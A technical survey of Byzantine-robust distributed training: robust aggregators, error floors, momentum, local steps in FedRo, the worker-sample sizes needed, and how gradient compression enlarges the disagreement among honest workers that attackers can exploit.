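# Byzantine-robust training with local steps, compressed gradients and late updates

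## How a server averages reports it cannot trust

Byzantine-robust training methods train one machine-learning model on many computers when some of them may send wrong results. A central *server* holds the model, and n *workers* hold the data. Training aims to lower the *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model performs on the data. To help, the workers compute *gradients*. A gradient is a list of numbers, often millions, with one for each parameter of the model. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step the other way lowers the loss. When the data never leave the workers, the training is called federated learning.

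Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling*, break a synchronous round into three steps. First, every worker computes a gradient at the current model, usually on a small random sample of its data, and sends it to the server. Second, the server waits for all n gradients, averages them and moves the model slightly in the direction opposite to the average. Third, it sends the new model to every worker. Training repeats this for T rounds, typically hundreds or thousands.

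A single worker can control the result when the server takes a plain average. Suppose five workers each report one number: 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and one million. The first four average 1.0, but the mean of all five is 200,000.8. The fifth worker can move the mean to any value v by sending 5v − 4. The median, which sorts the reports and takes the middle one, gives 1.0, and it would still give 1.0 if the last report were a billion.

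A *Byzantine worker* is one that may send anything. The term comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease on the "Byzantine generals" problem, and it covers broken hardware, software bugs, poisoned data and deliberate sabotage. Proofs assume sabotage, the worst of these. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026) lets Byzantine workers see all the other workers' messages, know the server's rule for combining them, and coordinate. If b of the n workers are Byzantine, no method can give a guarantee once b reaches n/2, because the two halves could then swap roles without changing anything the server receives. Every result here therefore assumes b < n/2.

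### The robustness condition

A median in place of a mean is one example of a *robust aggregator*: a rule that takes n messages and returns something close to the average of the honest ones. How close it can come depends on how much the honest messages agree. Call the mean squared distance of the honest messages from their own average the *honest spread*. In the example it is (0.01 + 0 + 0 + 0.01)/4 = 0.005. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, turned this into the definition that much later work uses. A rule F is (n, b, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors x₁, …, xₙ and any group S of n − b of them with average x̄,

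‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ × (mean of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over the workers i in S).

In words, the squared distance of the output from the honest average is at most κ times the honest spread. The inequality has to hold for *every* group of n − b messages, because the server does not know which workers are honest. A smaller κ is better, but κ cannot reach zero. Suppose n − b workers send 0 and b workers send 1. If the zeros are the honest group, their spread is zero and the rule must return 0. But the honest group might instead consist of all the ones and n − 2b of the zeros. Its average is b/(n − b), and the squared error of the answer 0 is b/(n − 2b) times the group's spread. So no rule has κ below b/(n − 2b). If one worker in five is Byzantine, this limit is 1/3, somewhat more than b/n = 0.2, so "κ of order b/n" is only a rough description.

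Allouah and colleagues worked out κ for the common rules. Below, r stands for b/(n − 2b).

| Rule | What it returns | κ | κ when b/n = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | In each coordinate, the mean after discarding the b largest and b smallest values | 6r(1 + r) | 2.7 |
| Krum | The single message whose n − b nearest neighbours lie closest to it | 6(1 + r) | 8 |
| Geometric median | The point with the smallest total distance to all messages | 4(1 + r)² | 7.1 |
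| Coordinate-wise median | In each coordinate, the middle value | (1 + r)², times a constant | 1.8, times a constant |
| Any rule at all | | at least r | 0.33 |

Only the trimmed mean's κ falls to zero as the Byzantine share does. The other three rules keep some error even when attackers are very rare, because they estimate a typical message, which can differ from the average. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example without attackers, in which an odd number of honest workers each report +1 or −1 with equal chance. The true mean is 0, but the median and Krum return +1 or −1 however many workers there are. The paper reports the same failure, also without attackers, on a version of the handwritten-digit set MNIST in which each digit was half as common as the one before. The median-type rules reached only about 75% accuracy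 there, which is the combined share of the two most common digits.

Two repairs change the messages before they reach the aggregator. *Bucketing*, from *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020), shuffles the messages, averages them in small groups of s and passes on the group averages. This reduces the spread by a factor of s but can make the Byzantine share up to s times larger. *Nearest-neighbour mixing*, from *Fixing by Mixing*, replaces each message with the average of its n − b nearest neighbours, which reduces κ to at most 8b/(n − b) × (κ + 1). For Krum with one Byzantine worker in fifty, this lowers the bound from 6.1 to about 1.2. With one in five, the formula gives 18, which is worse than Krum alone, and the bound cannot improve on the original rule once b/n passes 1/9. Mixing still helped in an experiment above that share.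 With 4 Byzantine workers among 17, and honest workers holding very different digits, it raised Krum's worst accuracy over five attacks from 10%, equivalent to guessing, to 70%.

*Centered clipping*, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed in the paper on history, works differently. The server starts from a guess v of the honest average, usually the previous round's result, and shortens every message's difference from v to a maximum length c before averaging the differences:

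new v = v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v) × min(1, c/‖xᵢ − v‖).

With v = 1.0 and c = 0.2, the five reports contribute −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the result is 1.04. No single worker can move the output by more than c/n, whatever it sends. The method needs little computation, and once the server has fixed v, it can process messages one at a time, which helps when they arrive at different moments. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the radius c, which ought to match the spread of the honest reports. The proof covers only Byzantine shares up to 0.1, and the constant in its error bound is 4,000, which Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to improve.

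Their bound, like those in several later papers, uses a slightly different definition. If any two honest messages lie within mean squared distance ρ² of each other, the output must lie within mean squared distance C(b/n)ρ² of the honest average, for some constant C. Here C·b/n plays the same role as κ, so κ denotes either one from here on.

### Disagreement is the attacker's room

Taking square roots in the definition shows that an attacker can push the output about √(κ × honest spread) away from the honest average. The server cannot rule this output out, because it would be acceptable for some honest group with that much disagreement.

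The trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest of the five reports and averages the rest, which gives 1.033, an error of 0.033. An attacker who sends 1.1 instead of one million gets the same result, so sending an extreme value gains nothing. If the honest workers disagree ten times as much and report 0, 1, 1 and 2, their average is still 1.0, but an attacker who sends 2, the same value as one of the honest workers, moves the trimmed mean to 1.33. The error grows tenfold because the disagreement does.

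Anything that makes honest messages disagree therefore helps the attacker, including measures that somebody adopted purely for speed.

### The error floor

One bad round does little damage. To see what happens over many, assume the loss is *smooth*: its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the model moves. Take steps of size 1/L, and let e be the error of the aggregator's output, measured from the true gradient g. Smoothness then implies that one step changes the loss by at most

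(‖e‖² − ‖g‖²) / 2L.

The loss is certain to fall as long as the gradient g is longer than the error e. Suppose every worker computes an exact gradient on all its data. Honest messages then differ only because the workers' data differ, and ζ² bounds this difference, called *heterogeneity*. The aggregator keeps ‖e‖² below κζ², so the loss is no longer guaranteed to fall once ‖g‖² has dropped to κζ². Allouah and colleagues prove in *Fixing by Mixing* that the model their method returns has a squared gradient norm of at most 4κζ² + 4L(F₀ − F*)/T, where F₀ is the starting loss and F* the lowest possible. The second term shrinks as the number of rounds T grows, but the first, called the *error floor*, does not.

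Bounds of this kind guarantee a model close to a *stationary point*, where the gradient is zero. Nobody can guarantee the lowest loss when the loss is nonconvex, as it is for neural networks.

In practice, workers compute gradients on small random samples, which adds noise of variance σ² to each message. The spread among honest messages becomes roughly σ² + ζ², and the error floor rises to the order of κ(σ² + ζ²). *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) obtains this floor for its method, FedRo, when each worker takes a single step per round. Taking small steps lets honest noise cancel over many rounds, but the noise still has a lasting effect because an attacker can hide within it and push in the same direction every round, and those pushes add up.

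### Learning from history

Methods can avoid the noise part of the floor, but only if they remember which worker sent what, as Karimireddy and colleagues proved in their paper on history. For any method whose result does not change when the messages within each round are shuffled, there is a simple bowl-shaped loss of curvature μ on which the error stays of order (b/n)σ²/μ however long the method runs. The median, Krum and the trimmed mean are all such methods when the server applies them to fresh gradients. Intuitively, b workers can send in every round the unusual values that a different honest population would occasionally produce. The server cannot distinguish these two cases from shuffled messages, but it can if it remembers who sent them, because the unusual values keep coming from the same workers.

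*Worker momentum* is the simplest way to use the names. Each worker keeps a running average m of its own gradients and sends that in place of the latest one:

m ← (1 − β) × (new gradient) + β × m.

With β = 0.9, this averages over roughly the last ten gradients and cuts the noise variance to about a tenth. The attacker's room scales with the square root of the variance, so it shrinks by a factor of about three, while a steady malicious push stays the same size and now stands out. Any fixed β lowers the error floor without removing its σ² part. To remove that part, Karimireddy and colleagues raise β toward 1 as the planned number of rounds grows. They also reduce the step size in proportion, because m contains gradients from older models and the model must not have moved far since. For workers with identical data, the average squared gradient norm then falls, up to constants, like √(σ²(1/n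 + b/n)/T). Adding workers reduces the 1/n term but not b/n if the Byzantine fraction stays the same. With 5 Byzantine workers among 25, reaching the same bound takes six times as many rounds as with none.

In the momentum form of *variance reduction*, a worker computes each new sample's gradient at both the new model and the previous one, and uses the difference to correct its old average for the change in model. This improves the rate from T^(−1/2) to T^(−2/3), but it takes a second gradient per step and requires the loss to be smooth on every individual sample. Li and colleagues list the floors of several recent methods that combine compression with momentum or variance reduction, and in the best of them only the κζ² term remains.

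The argument for memory requires the same workers to be Byzantine throughout training. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if the set of Byzantine workers can change every round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024), which treats momentum as the leading approach, also points out that a worker that misbehaved and then recovered may keep sending a running average that still contains its old misbehaviour. In federated systems that sample a small random subset of workers each round, a worker may take part only a few times and so have little history to average. Allouah and colleagues leave the σ² term in FedRo's floor for that reason.

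### Why different data leave a permanent error

No amount of memory removes the ζ² part. A worker whose gradient is always far from the rest may be an attacker, or it may hold the only data on some rare case. Waiting doesn't help the server tell which, because both kinds of worker keep sending the same thing. The example of zeros and ones that limited κ applies here too, with gradients in place of numbers and no noise to average out. In the bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that any algorithm must leave a squared gradient norm of order (b/n)ζ² on some problem, however many gradients it computes. Momentum with a good aggregator reaches that order, so no general guarantee can lower the floor κζ² by more than a constant factor.

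Training can avoid the bound if the honest workers' disagreement is assumed to shrink along with the gradient, staying below B²‖g‖² instead of a fixed ζ². This happens when the model is large enough to fit everybody's data at once. Disagreement then vanishes near the solution, so attackers can no longer hide within it, and training can converge fully. The proof requires B² < 1/(60C·b/n). With the proven constant for centered clipping and a tenth of workers Byzantine, honest gradients must be within about 0.65% of their average, which real data will not satisfy. The constants are surely pessimistic, but the theorem does not show by how much.

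### The standard attacks

Experiments test these methods against a small set of named attacks, and the same names recur throughout the literature:

- In *sign flipping*, a Byzantine worker sends its gradient with the sign reversed.
- In *ALIE*, short for "a little is enough", the attackers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest messages in each coordinate and send the mean shifted by a small multiple of the standard deviation.
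- In *inner-product manipulation*, also called "Fall of Empires" or just "Empire", they send a negative multiple of the honest average, so that the combined result may point against the true gradient.
- In *mimic*, they all copy one honest worker, which gives that worker's data far too much weight.

Some studies add *label flipping*, where the worker trains honestly on falsified labels.

When workers hold different data, the mimic attack can do damage by sending only genuine gradients, which no filter can recognize as false. In the bucketing paper's test on MNIST, with 5 Byzantine workers among 25 and each honest worker holding different digits, Krum fell to 37% accuracy and the coordinate-wise median to 64%. Centered clipping scored 92% and the plain average 93%, though the plain average offers no protection against a worker that sends very large values. With identically distributed data,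 all four stayed at 90% or above.

The most harmful attack depends on the aggregation rule. In the 17-worker experiment from *Fixing by Mixing*, the geometric median reached 92% accuracy under ALIE but only 58% under sign flipping, so Allouah and colleagues rank methods by their worst result over all attacks. That result only measures the harm from known attacks, while a theorem also covers attacks nobody has thought of, under its assumptions and usually with loose constants.

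### Three ways to save time, and the notation

The guarantees above assume that every worker sends a full gradient, computed at the current model, in every round. This is slow, so large systems use three alternatives. With *local steps*, each worker takes several training steps on its own before reporting, which reduces the number of communication rounds. *Compression* makes each message smaller by sending only some of the numbers or by rounding them. With *asynchrony*, the server uses each gradient as soon as it arrives instead of waiting for the slowest machine. Each method also introduces new differences between honest messages, because local models drift apart, compression discards different information at different workers, and late gradients are computed at older models. Asynchrony also lets a fast Byzantine worker report more often than the others.

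The symbols below keep one meaning throughout, whatever letters the original papers use.

| Symbol or term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n, b, T | Number of workers, number of Byzantine workers, number of rounds |
| κ | Quality of the robust aggregator; smaller is better, at best of order b/n |
| Honest spread | Mean squared distance of the honest messages from their own average |
| Error floor | The part of an error bound that more rounds do not reduce |
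| σ² | Variance of a gradient computed on a random sample |
| ζ² | Heterogeneity: how far honest workers' true gradients differ because their data differ |
| L | Smoothness: a bound on how fast the gradient changes as the model moves |
| K | Local steps a worker takes before it reports |
| Drift | Divergence of honest workers' models during their local steps |
| ω | Error of an unbiased compressor, which is right on average: at most ω times the squared length of the vector |
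| Contractive compressor | One that may be biased but always removes a fixed share of the squared error |
| Error feedback | A memory of what compression left out, which corrects later messages |
| τ | Delay: the number of model updates between a worker's fetching the model and the arrival of its gradient |
| Arrival share | Byzantine fraction of the updates received, as opposed to the fraction of workers |
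| Flooding | Sending updates so often that a few workers dominate the arrivals |
| Trusted data | A small clean dataset on the server for judging incoming updates |

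## Several local training steps before each report

With *local steps*, a worker takes K training steps on its own copy of the model, then sends one report covering all of them. FedAvg, the standard method of federated learning, works this way, and its server takes the plain average of the reports.

The workers' copies of the model start each round equal and then separate between reports. This separation is called *drift*, and it has two causes. Workers draw different random samples, which push the copies in random directions even if all workers hold the same data. When the data differ, each copy also moves toward the model that best fits its own worker's data, in roughly the same direction at every step.

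Honest workers drift apart during local training, and an attacker has more room to do harm when they disagree more. Whether drift helps attackers overall depends on how fast the disagreement grows compared with the useful progress made in the same K steps.

### FedRo, step by step

FedRo is FedAvg with a robust aggregator in place of the average. One round has four steps:

1. The server picks n̂ of the n workers at random and sends them the current model x.
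2. Each honest worker in the sample copies x. It draws a data sample, computes the gradient at its own copy and moves the copy by η times that gradient, in the opposite direction. It does this K times.
3. The worker sends its total change, which is its final copy minus x. A Byzantine worker sends any vector it likes.
4. The server runs the n̂ changes through the aggregator and moves x by ηₛ times the result.

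After T rounds, the method returns one of the models produced during training, chosen at random. The aggregator has a parameter b̂, the number of Byzantine reports it must withstand in one sample, and b̂ must be less than n̂/2. When K = 1 and every sample includes every worker, FedRo becomes the ordinary robust training of the previous section.

The local step size η determines how far the local copies of the model drift apart, while the server step size ηₛ only rescales the combined update.

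### The theorem, term by term

Allouah and colleagues assume smooth losses, bounded noise σ² and bounded heterogeneity ζ². The step sizes must satisfy η ≤ 1/(16LK) and ηηₛ ≤ 1/(36LK). As long as no sample contains more than b̂ Byzantine workers, the squared gradient norm, averaged over all rounds, is then at most the sum of these four terms:

| Source of error | Size | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
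| Starting point | 5(F₀ − F*)/(TKηηₛ) | More rounds |
| Random samples of data and workers | (20LKηηₛ/n̂) × (σ²/K + 6(1 − (n̂ − b̂)/(n − b))ζ²) | Smaller steps, more workers per round |
| Drift | (10/3)η²L²(K − 1)(σ² + 4Kζ²) | Smaller local steps |
| Byzantine workers | 165κ(σ²/K + 6ζ²) | More local steps, for the σ² part only |

Only the last term is an error floor. The other three vanish if the step size shrinks suitably as the number of planned rounds grows, and the drift term then falls like T^(−2/3). Even at the largest step size that the conditions allow with ηₛ = 1, the drift term is only about 0.001 for K = 10, σ² = 1 and ζ² = 0.1.

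Single-step training had σ² in its floor where FedRo has σ²/K. To see why, follow the changes that honest workers send. Each local step adds random noise of variance η²σ². The noise at one step averages zero whatever happened before, so variances add, and after K steps the total is about Kη²σ². The pull of a worker's own data doesn't cancel like this. It pushes the copy the same way K times and adds about K²η²ζ² to the spread. The proof gives an upper limit for the honest spread of

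3Kη²σ² + 18K²η²ζ².

The spread grows with K, but so does the honest workers' progress. K steps move a copy by about Kη times the gradient, so the squared distance it moves is about K²η² times the gradient's squared norm. Dividing the spread by K²η² leaves 3σ²/K + 18ζ², and multiplying by 55κ gives the floor in the table.

Relative to the progress made in a round, local steps therefore reduce the differences between honest workers that come from noise, but not those that come from their data. Allouah and colleagues add that the lower bound for methods that ignore who sent which message also holds with local steps, so no such method can improve the order of this error floor when κ is of order b/n.

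### An earlier bound that grows with K

Data and Diggavi (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning*, gave what they believed to be the first analysis of Byzantine-robust training with local steps, and their bound moves in the opposite direction. Their server divides each worker's change by the step size to recover the sum of the worker's K gradients, then filters these sums with a method from robust statistics. The filter searches for a direction in which the reports vary too much, lowers the weight of the reports that deviate most in that direction, and drops any report whose weight falls below one half. Once the variation is acceptable, it averages the remaining reports.

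For nonconvex losses, their error bound has a part that shrinks with the number of rounds and a part that doesn't. With one data point per gradient, the permanent part is

4.5 × (3E²/K + 11Kσ² + 36Kζ²),

where E² is a bound on the squared error of the filter and itself grows like K². Every piece is therefore proportional to K. The last two pieces remain even when no worker is Byzantine, although plain FedAvg has no such floor.

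The two bounds can be compared for σ² = 1, ζ² = 0.1 and b/n = 0.2, with b/n standing in for κ:

| | K = 1 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| FedRo, order of the floor: κ(σ²/K + ζ²) | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| FedRo, with the theorem's constants | 53 | 23 |
| Data and Diggavi, order of the floor: K(σ² + ζ²) | 1.1 | 11 |
| Data and Diggavi, with constants, leaving out the filter's error | 66 | 657 |

The bounds in the rows with constants are far too large to be useful, even though FedRo's assumes κ = 0.2, which no rule reaches at this Byzantine share. Using the trimmed mean's κ of 2.7 would multiply FedRo's row by about 13. The constants also reduce the benefit of local steps. Ten steps lower FedRo's floor by a factor of 5.5 in the simplified formula but only 2.3 in the full one, because the theorem weights ζ² six times as heavily as σ².

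Most of the gap comes from the proofs, and a different aggregator wouldn't close it. Data and Diggavi bound the variance of K summed gradients by K²σ², the value it would have if the noise were the same at every step. FedRo's proof accounts for the noise partly cancelling between steps and gets Kσ². Data and Diggavi also treat the filter's error for the whole round as a disturbance to the last local step. An error of order K² is then compared with the progress of one step, and spreading it over the K steps still leaves a factor of K. FedRo's proof compares the error with the progress of the whole round, so the K² cancels.

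The proofs also treat drift differently, though both limit the local step to roughly 1/(LK). Data and Diggavi substitute that maximum into their drift bound early on, so a smaller step can no longer reduce the bound, whereas FedRo's theorem keeps η² in the drift term. FedRo also samples workers at random, which lets the differences between samples average out over many rounds, while the older algorithm allows the server to pick any subset.

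Other limits come from the filter, which needs at least three quarters of the sampled reports to be honest, whereas FedRo can use any aggregator that works when fewer than half are Byzantine. The filter's error bound contains a factor 1 + 4d/(3n̂), where d is the number of model parameters. With n̂ = 26 reports and a million parameters, the factor is about 51,000. The guarantee can also fail by chance. With a fifth of the reports Byzantine, keeping the probability of failure below 1% over 500 rounds would require sampling about 87,000 workers.

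### Drift and the attacker's room

A small example shows when drift matters. Suppose the model is a single number x and worker i has the loss ½(x − mᵢ)². The gradient is x − mᵢ, so the loss is smallest at x = mᵢ. Every loss has curvature 1. Four honest workers have m = 0, 1, 1 and 2, and a fifth worker is Byzantine.

With η = 0.1, one local step covers a tenth of the distance from x to mᵢ. Ten steps cover 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The changes that workers send, and the standard deviation of those changes, are 6.5 times as large after ten steps as after one. An attacker can therefore shift its report 6.5 times as far and still hide among the honest reports.

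The attack nevertheless does not shift the final model any further. Suppose the server uses the trimmed mean and the attacker always reports as though its own m were 2. When x = 1.33, the five changes after one local step are −0.133, −0.033, −0.033, 0.067 and 0.067. Discarding the largest and smallest leaves three numbers that add up to zero, so the model stays there. After ten local steps, the honest workers' changes and the attacker's are all 6.5 times as large, so the three remaining numbers still add up to zero. The model settles at 1.33 instead of the honest optimum 1 in both cases, but it gets there sooner with ten steps.

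Local steps look even better when gradients are noisy. If each gradient has noise of variance σ², the noise variance relative to the squared pull falls from σ² to 0.109σ² after ten steps. FedRo's theorem predicts a fall to about a tenth, and drift accounts for the small excess.

The analysis so far relied on equal curvature. If half of the honest workers instead have the loss ½x² and the other half have 5(x − 1)², which has ten times the curvature, the average loss is lowest at x = 10/11 ≈ 0.909. The table shows where honest training settles with a plain average, and how far a small attack can move that point.

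| | One step of 0.1 | Ten steps of 0.1 | Ten steps of 1/3600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting point without an attacker | 0.909 | 0.606 | 0.908 |
| Largest shift by an attacker, for small κ | 0.165√κ | 0.478√κ | 0.167√κ |

Taking ten local steps of size 0.1 moves the resting point a third of the way toward zero even without an attack, and nearly triples how far an attacker can move it. The steep workers reach their own minimum in the first step and stay there for the other nine, while the flat workers keep moving toward zero. The reports therefore no longer reflect how much each worker's loss rises when the model moves, and the honest workers' pull stops growing in proportion to the spread.

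The last column uses the largest local step that FedRo's theorem permits in this example when ηₛ = 1, which is 1/(36 × 10 × 10). Both distortions nearly disappear, but a round moves the model only about 1/55 as far as ten steps of 0.1 do. In the equal-curvature example, a step of 0.1 exceeded the theorem's limit by a factor of 36 and did no harm. The limit is therefore sufficient but often stricter than necessary, and a server that doesn't know its workers' losses can't determine whether a larger step would be safe.

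A local step size that is too large can also make training diverge. Suppose the steep curvature rises from 10 to 21 while η stays at 0.1. With one step per round, the average curvature of 11 determines the update, and the distance to the optimum shrinks tenfold each round. With ten local steps, each steep worker overshoots its own minimum by a growing amount, because no flat worker's report reaches it between steps to correct it. The model's distance from its resting point then grows by 47% every round, even if no worker misbehaves.

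### A larger batch gives the same noise reduction

A worker can get the σ²/K in FedRo's floor without local steps. It can compute all K gradients at the model it received, average them and send the result. This takes the same computation and communication as K local steps, reduces the noise variance to σ²/K, and causes no drift.

FedRo's theorem also covers a batch K times larger, with one local step and σ² replaced by σ²/K. For the same total step Kηηₛ, the drift term disappears and the other terms stay the same, so the guarantee is slightly better than for K local steps. The difference is small because the step-size conditions limit how far local training can go. With ηₛ = 1, K local steps together may move a worker's copy of the model no further than one step of size 1/(36L) would. Local training under these conditions is close to using a large batch whose gradients come from K slightly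 different models. The difference is larger in the bound of Data and Diggavi, where a larger batch lowers the noise part of the floor and more local steps raise it.

The case for local steps rests on practical experience and the possibility of taking larger steps than the theorem allows. Consider a loss with curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in another. A single step must have a step size below 0.02 to avoid diverging in the steep direction, so it covers at most 2% of the remaining distance in the flat one. Ten steps of size 0.01 cover 9.6%. If the workers' losses have similar curvature, a single step cannot match this progress in one round, however large the batch. However, a step size of 0.01 is 160 times larger than the theorem allows.

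Training without attackers has the same gap between theory and experience. *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning* (Patel, Glasgow and colleagues) notes that local training often outperforms large batches in practice, and proves that the usual assumptions about differences between workers' gradients, such as a bound on ζ², cannot explain its success. A proof that local steps beat a larger batch under attack would therefore probably need a finer description of how the workers' losses differ, such as a limit on the differences in curvature that caused the trouble above.

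### The experiments with K from 5 to 35

Allouah and colleagues tested local steps on two image-recognition tasks with 150 workers each. They divided 5% of FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, unevenly among the workers. They divided CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of ten kinds of object, uniformly, so heterogeneity had little effect on that task. The server combined nearest-neighbour mixing with the trimmed mean, and the attackers used sign flipping, ALIE, Empire and mimic.

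The experiments varied K from 5 to 35 and set the local step size to 1/K, so that the total distance a worker's model moved between reports stayed roughly the same. Accuracy under the stronger attacks rose with K on both datasets. This fits the theorem and the large-batch explanation equally well, because K steps of size 1/K average K gradients from nearby models. The experiments include no run with a batch K times as large for comparison.

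The FEMNIST runs also sampled too few workers for the guarantee to apply. They had 30 Byzantine workers but sampled 26 workers per round, which Allouah and colleagues had calculated for 15 Byzantine workers. For 30, the same formula gives 57. Counting the possible samples gives a chance of about 6% that Byzantine workers make up at least half of the sample in at least one of the 500 rounds. For CIFAR-10, the description of the runs gives 15 Byzantine workers but the list of settings gives 30, so it is unclear whether those runs met the condition.

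### The danger of sampling too few workers

An aggregator can resist a minority of attackers, but a random sample of workers may contain a majority of attackers even when the whole population doesn't. In the extreme case, each round samples only one worker. If 10% of workers are Byzantine, the chance of picking an honest worker in all 500 rounds is 0.9⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 10²³, and a single Byzantine pick is enough to give an attacker control of the model.

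Allouah and colleagues derive a safe sample size from a standard bound on random samples. Write β = b/n. The chance that Byzantine workers make up a share α or more of a sample of n̂ is at most exp(−n̂D), where

D = α ln(α/β) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − β)).

D measures how unusual a sample with share α would be. It is zero when α = β and grows as α moves away. There are T rounds, and each gives the attackers another chance. To keep the total risk below 1 − p, it is enough that T × exp(−n̂D) ≤ 1 − p. Setting α = ½, and adding small corrections because b̂ must be a whole number below n̂/2, gives the threshold

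n̂ = ln(4T/(1 − p))/D + 2, with the fraction rounded up and D = ½ ln(1/(4β(1 − β))).

For 15 Byzantine workers among 150, β = 0.1 and 4β(1 − β) = 0.36, so D = 0.511. With T = 500 and p = 0.99, the logarithm is ln 200,000 = 12.2. The fraction is 12.2/0.511 = 23.9, which rounds up to 24, and the threshold is 26. For the 1,500 rounds on CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives a threshold of 29.

Training for ten times as many rounds raises the threshold by only four or five workers. The threshold doesn't depend on the total number of workers, so 26 would be enough for 150 workers or for a million. It depends strongly on the Byzantine share, rising from 26 at 10% to 57 at 20% and about 600 at 40%.

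The formula is also conservative. Exact counting for the case of 15 in 150 shows that a sample of 15 already keeps an honest majority through all 500 rounds with probability above 99%. Some minimum sample size is still necessary whatever the choice of b̂. Allouah and colleagues prove that if the sample is below the threshold by more than a constant factor, and there are enough workers in total, the number of attackers will exceed the tolerance in some round with probability above 1 − p.

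They also looked for the threshold in an experiment on FEMNIST with 30 Byzantine workers among 150, and FedRo failed whenever the server sampled fewer than 30 workers in total. However, they set the whole model to zero whenever a sample contained more Byzantine workers than the aggregator could tolerate. The failures therefore show how often such samples occur, assuming that one such round is fatal, but not what a real attack would achieve in that round.

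A sample size just above the threshold keeps training safe from takeover but leaves a high error floor. With 26 workers per round, the runs with 15 Byzantine workers used b̂ = 11, so the aggregator had to tolerate 42% Byzantine workers, although only 10% of all workers were Byzantine. For the trimmed mean, the formula from the previous section gives κ ≈ 62. With all 150 workers in every round, κ would be 0.84 and the guaranteed floor would be about 73 times lower. Exact counting would allow b̂ = 9, which would lower κ to about 14.

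Larger samples bring the Byzantine share in the sample closer to the share in the population, up to a second threshold beyond which the floor no longer improves in order of magnitude. The formula for it is

n̂ = max(1/(½ − β)², 3/β) × ln(4T/(1 − p)) + 2,

again with rounding. For 1,000 workers, a fifth of them Byzantine, this gives 186, so sampling about 19% of the workers achieves the best possible order. For 150 workers with 10% Byzantine it gives 369, more than there are, and the server would have to use everybody. In ordinary federated learning each additional worker keeps reducing the leading error term, but here the floor remains however many take part.

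Another approach is to accept that attackers will sometimes hold a majority and limit what they can do with it. Malinovsky and others do this by clipping the differences between successive gradients, and Allouah and colleagues compare this method with FedRo. The method still needs all workers to take part in a random fraction q of the rounds, and its floor is of order ζ²/q. To keep computation comparable to FedRo's, q has to be about one over the number of data points per worker, so the floor is very high when workers have many data points.

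## Random sparsification and quantization

Compression shrinks each report instead of making reports rarer. Two simple compressors use randomness so that their errors cancel on average:

- *Random-k sparsification* keeps k of the gradient's d entries, chosen at random, multiplies them by d/k and replaces the others with zeros.
- *Random quantization* keeps every entry but rounds it to a coarse grid. An entry of 0.3 between the grid points 0 and 1 becomes 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7, so it still averages 0.3.

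Such a compressor Q is *unbiased*: the average of Q(x) over its random choices is x. The number ω measures its error:

average of ‖Q(x) − x‖² ≤ ω‖x‖².

Random-k scales each entry xⱼ to (d/k)xⱼ with probability k/d and sets it to zero otherwise. The result has variance (d/k − 1)xⱼ². Summing over the entries gives (d/k − 1)‖x‖², so ω = d/k − 1. Keeping one entry in ten gives ω = 9, so the error is typically three times as long as the vector.

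For quantization, ω depends on the grid. Randomly rounding an entry to one of its two neighbouring grid points gives a variance of at most a quarter of the squared gap between them. If the gap is a thousandth of the vector's length and the vector has a million entries, these variances add up to at most 0.25‖x‖², so ω ≤ 0.25. Each entry then takes 11 bits instead of the usual 32. Keeping a tenth of the entries in full precision takes 3.2 bits per original entry, plus the bits for their positions, but the error is far larger.

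### What compression adds to the honest spread

Suppose the honest workers hold gradients g₁, g₂, … with average ḡ and spread S, and each worker compresses its own gradient with its own random choices. The compression error averages zero whatever gᵢ is, so the squared errors simply add:

average of ‖Q(gᵢ) − ḡ‖² ≤ ω‖gᵢ‖² + ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖².

The mean of ‖gᵢ‖² over the honest workers is ‖ḡ‖² + S. The honest spread after compression is therefore at most

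ω‖ḡ‖² + (1 + ω)S.

Zhu and Ling (2021) used the same split in *BROADCAST* to bound the error of the geometric median on compressed messages. The part (1 + ω)S is the existing disagreement between the workers' gradients, magnified by compression. Compression also adds the part ω‖ḡ‖², which we call the *signal part* because it grows with the gradient the workers agree on.

The signal part appears alone when all honest workers compute the same gradient, say of length 1. Without compression the spread is zero, and a robust aggregator must return exactly this gradient whatever the attackers send. If each worker keeps a random tenth of the entries, the spread rises to 9. With κ = 0.2, the squared error of the aggregate can then reach 1.8, which exceeds the gradient's squared length of 1, so the loss is no longer guaranteed to fall. Further training doesn't restore the guarantee, because the spread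 shrinks only as fast as the squared length of the gradient.

The guarantee requires κω < 1, ignoring the small compression error in the average over honest workers. The smallest κ any rule can achieve is b/(n − 2b), and with that κ the condition becomes b/n < 1/(ω + 2).

| Entries kept | ω | Spread of identical gradients of length 1 | Byzantine share must stay below, with the best possible κ | The same, with the trimmed mean's κ |
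|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 11% |
| 1 in 4 | 3 | 3 | 20% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 9 | 9% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 99 | 1% | 0.17% |

Tighter bounds would not entirely remove these limits. Suppose 20 of 100 workers are Byzantine, and the 80 honest ones each send a random tenth of the coordinates of the same gradient. In each coordinate, about 8 honest messages are nonzero and 72 are zero. The trimmed mean discards the 20 largest and 20 smallest values, which removes all the nonzero ones in nearly every coordinate, so it returns zero there. Training stalls, and the attackers only need to be numerous enough to make the server trim that much. The coordinate-wise median returns zero even with no Byzantine workers.

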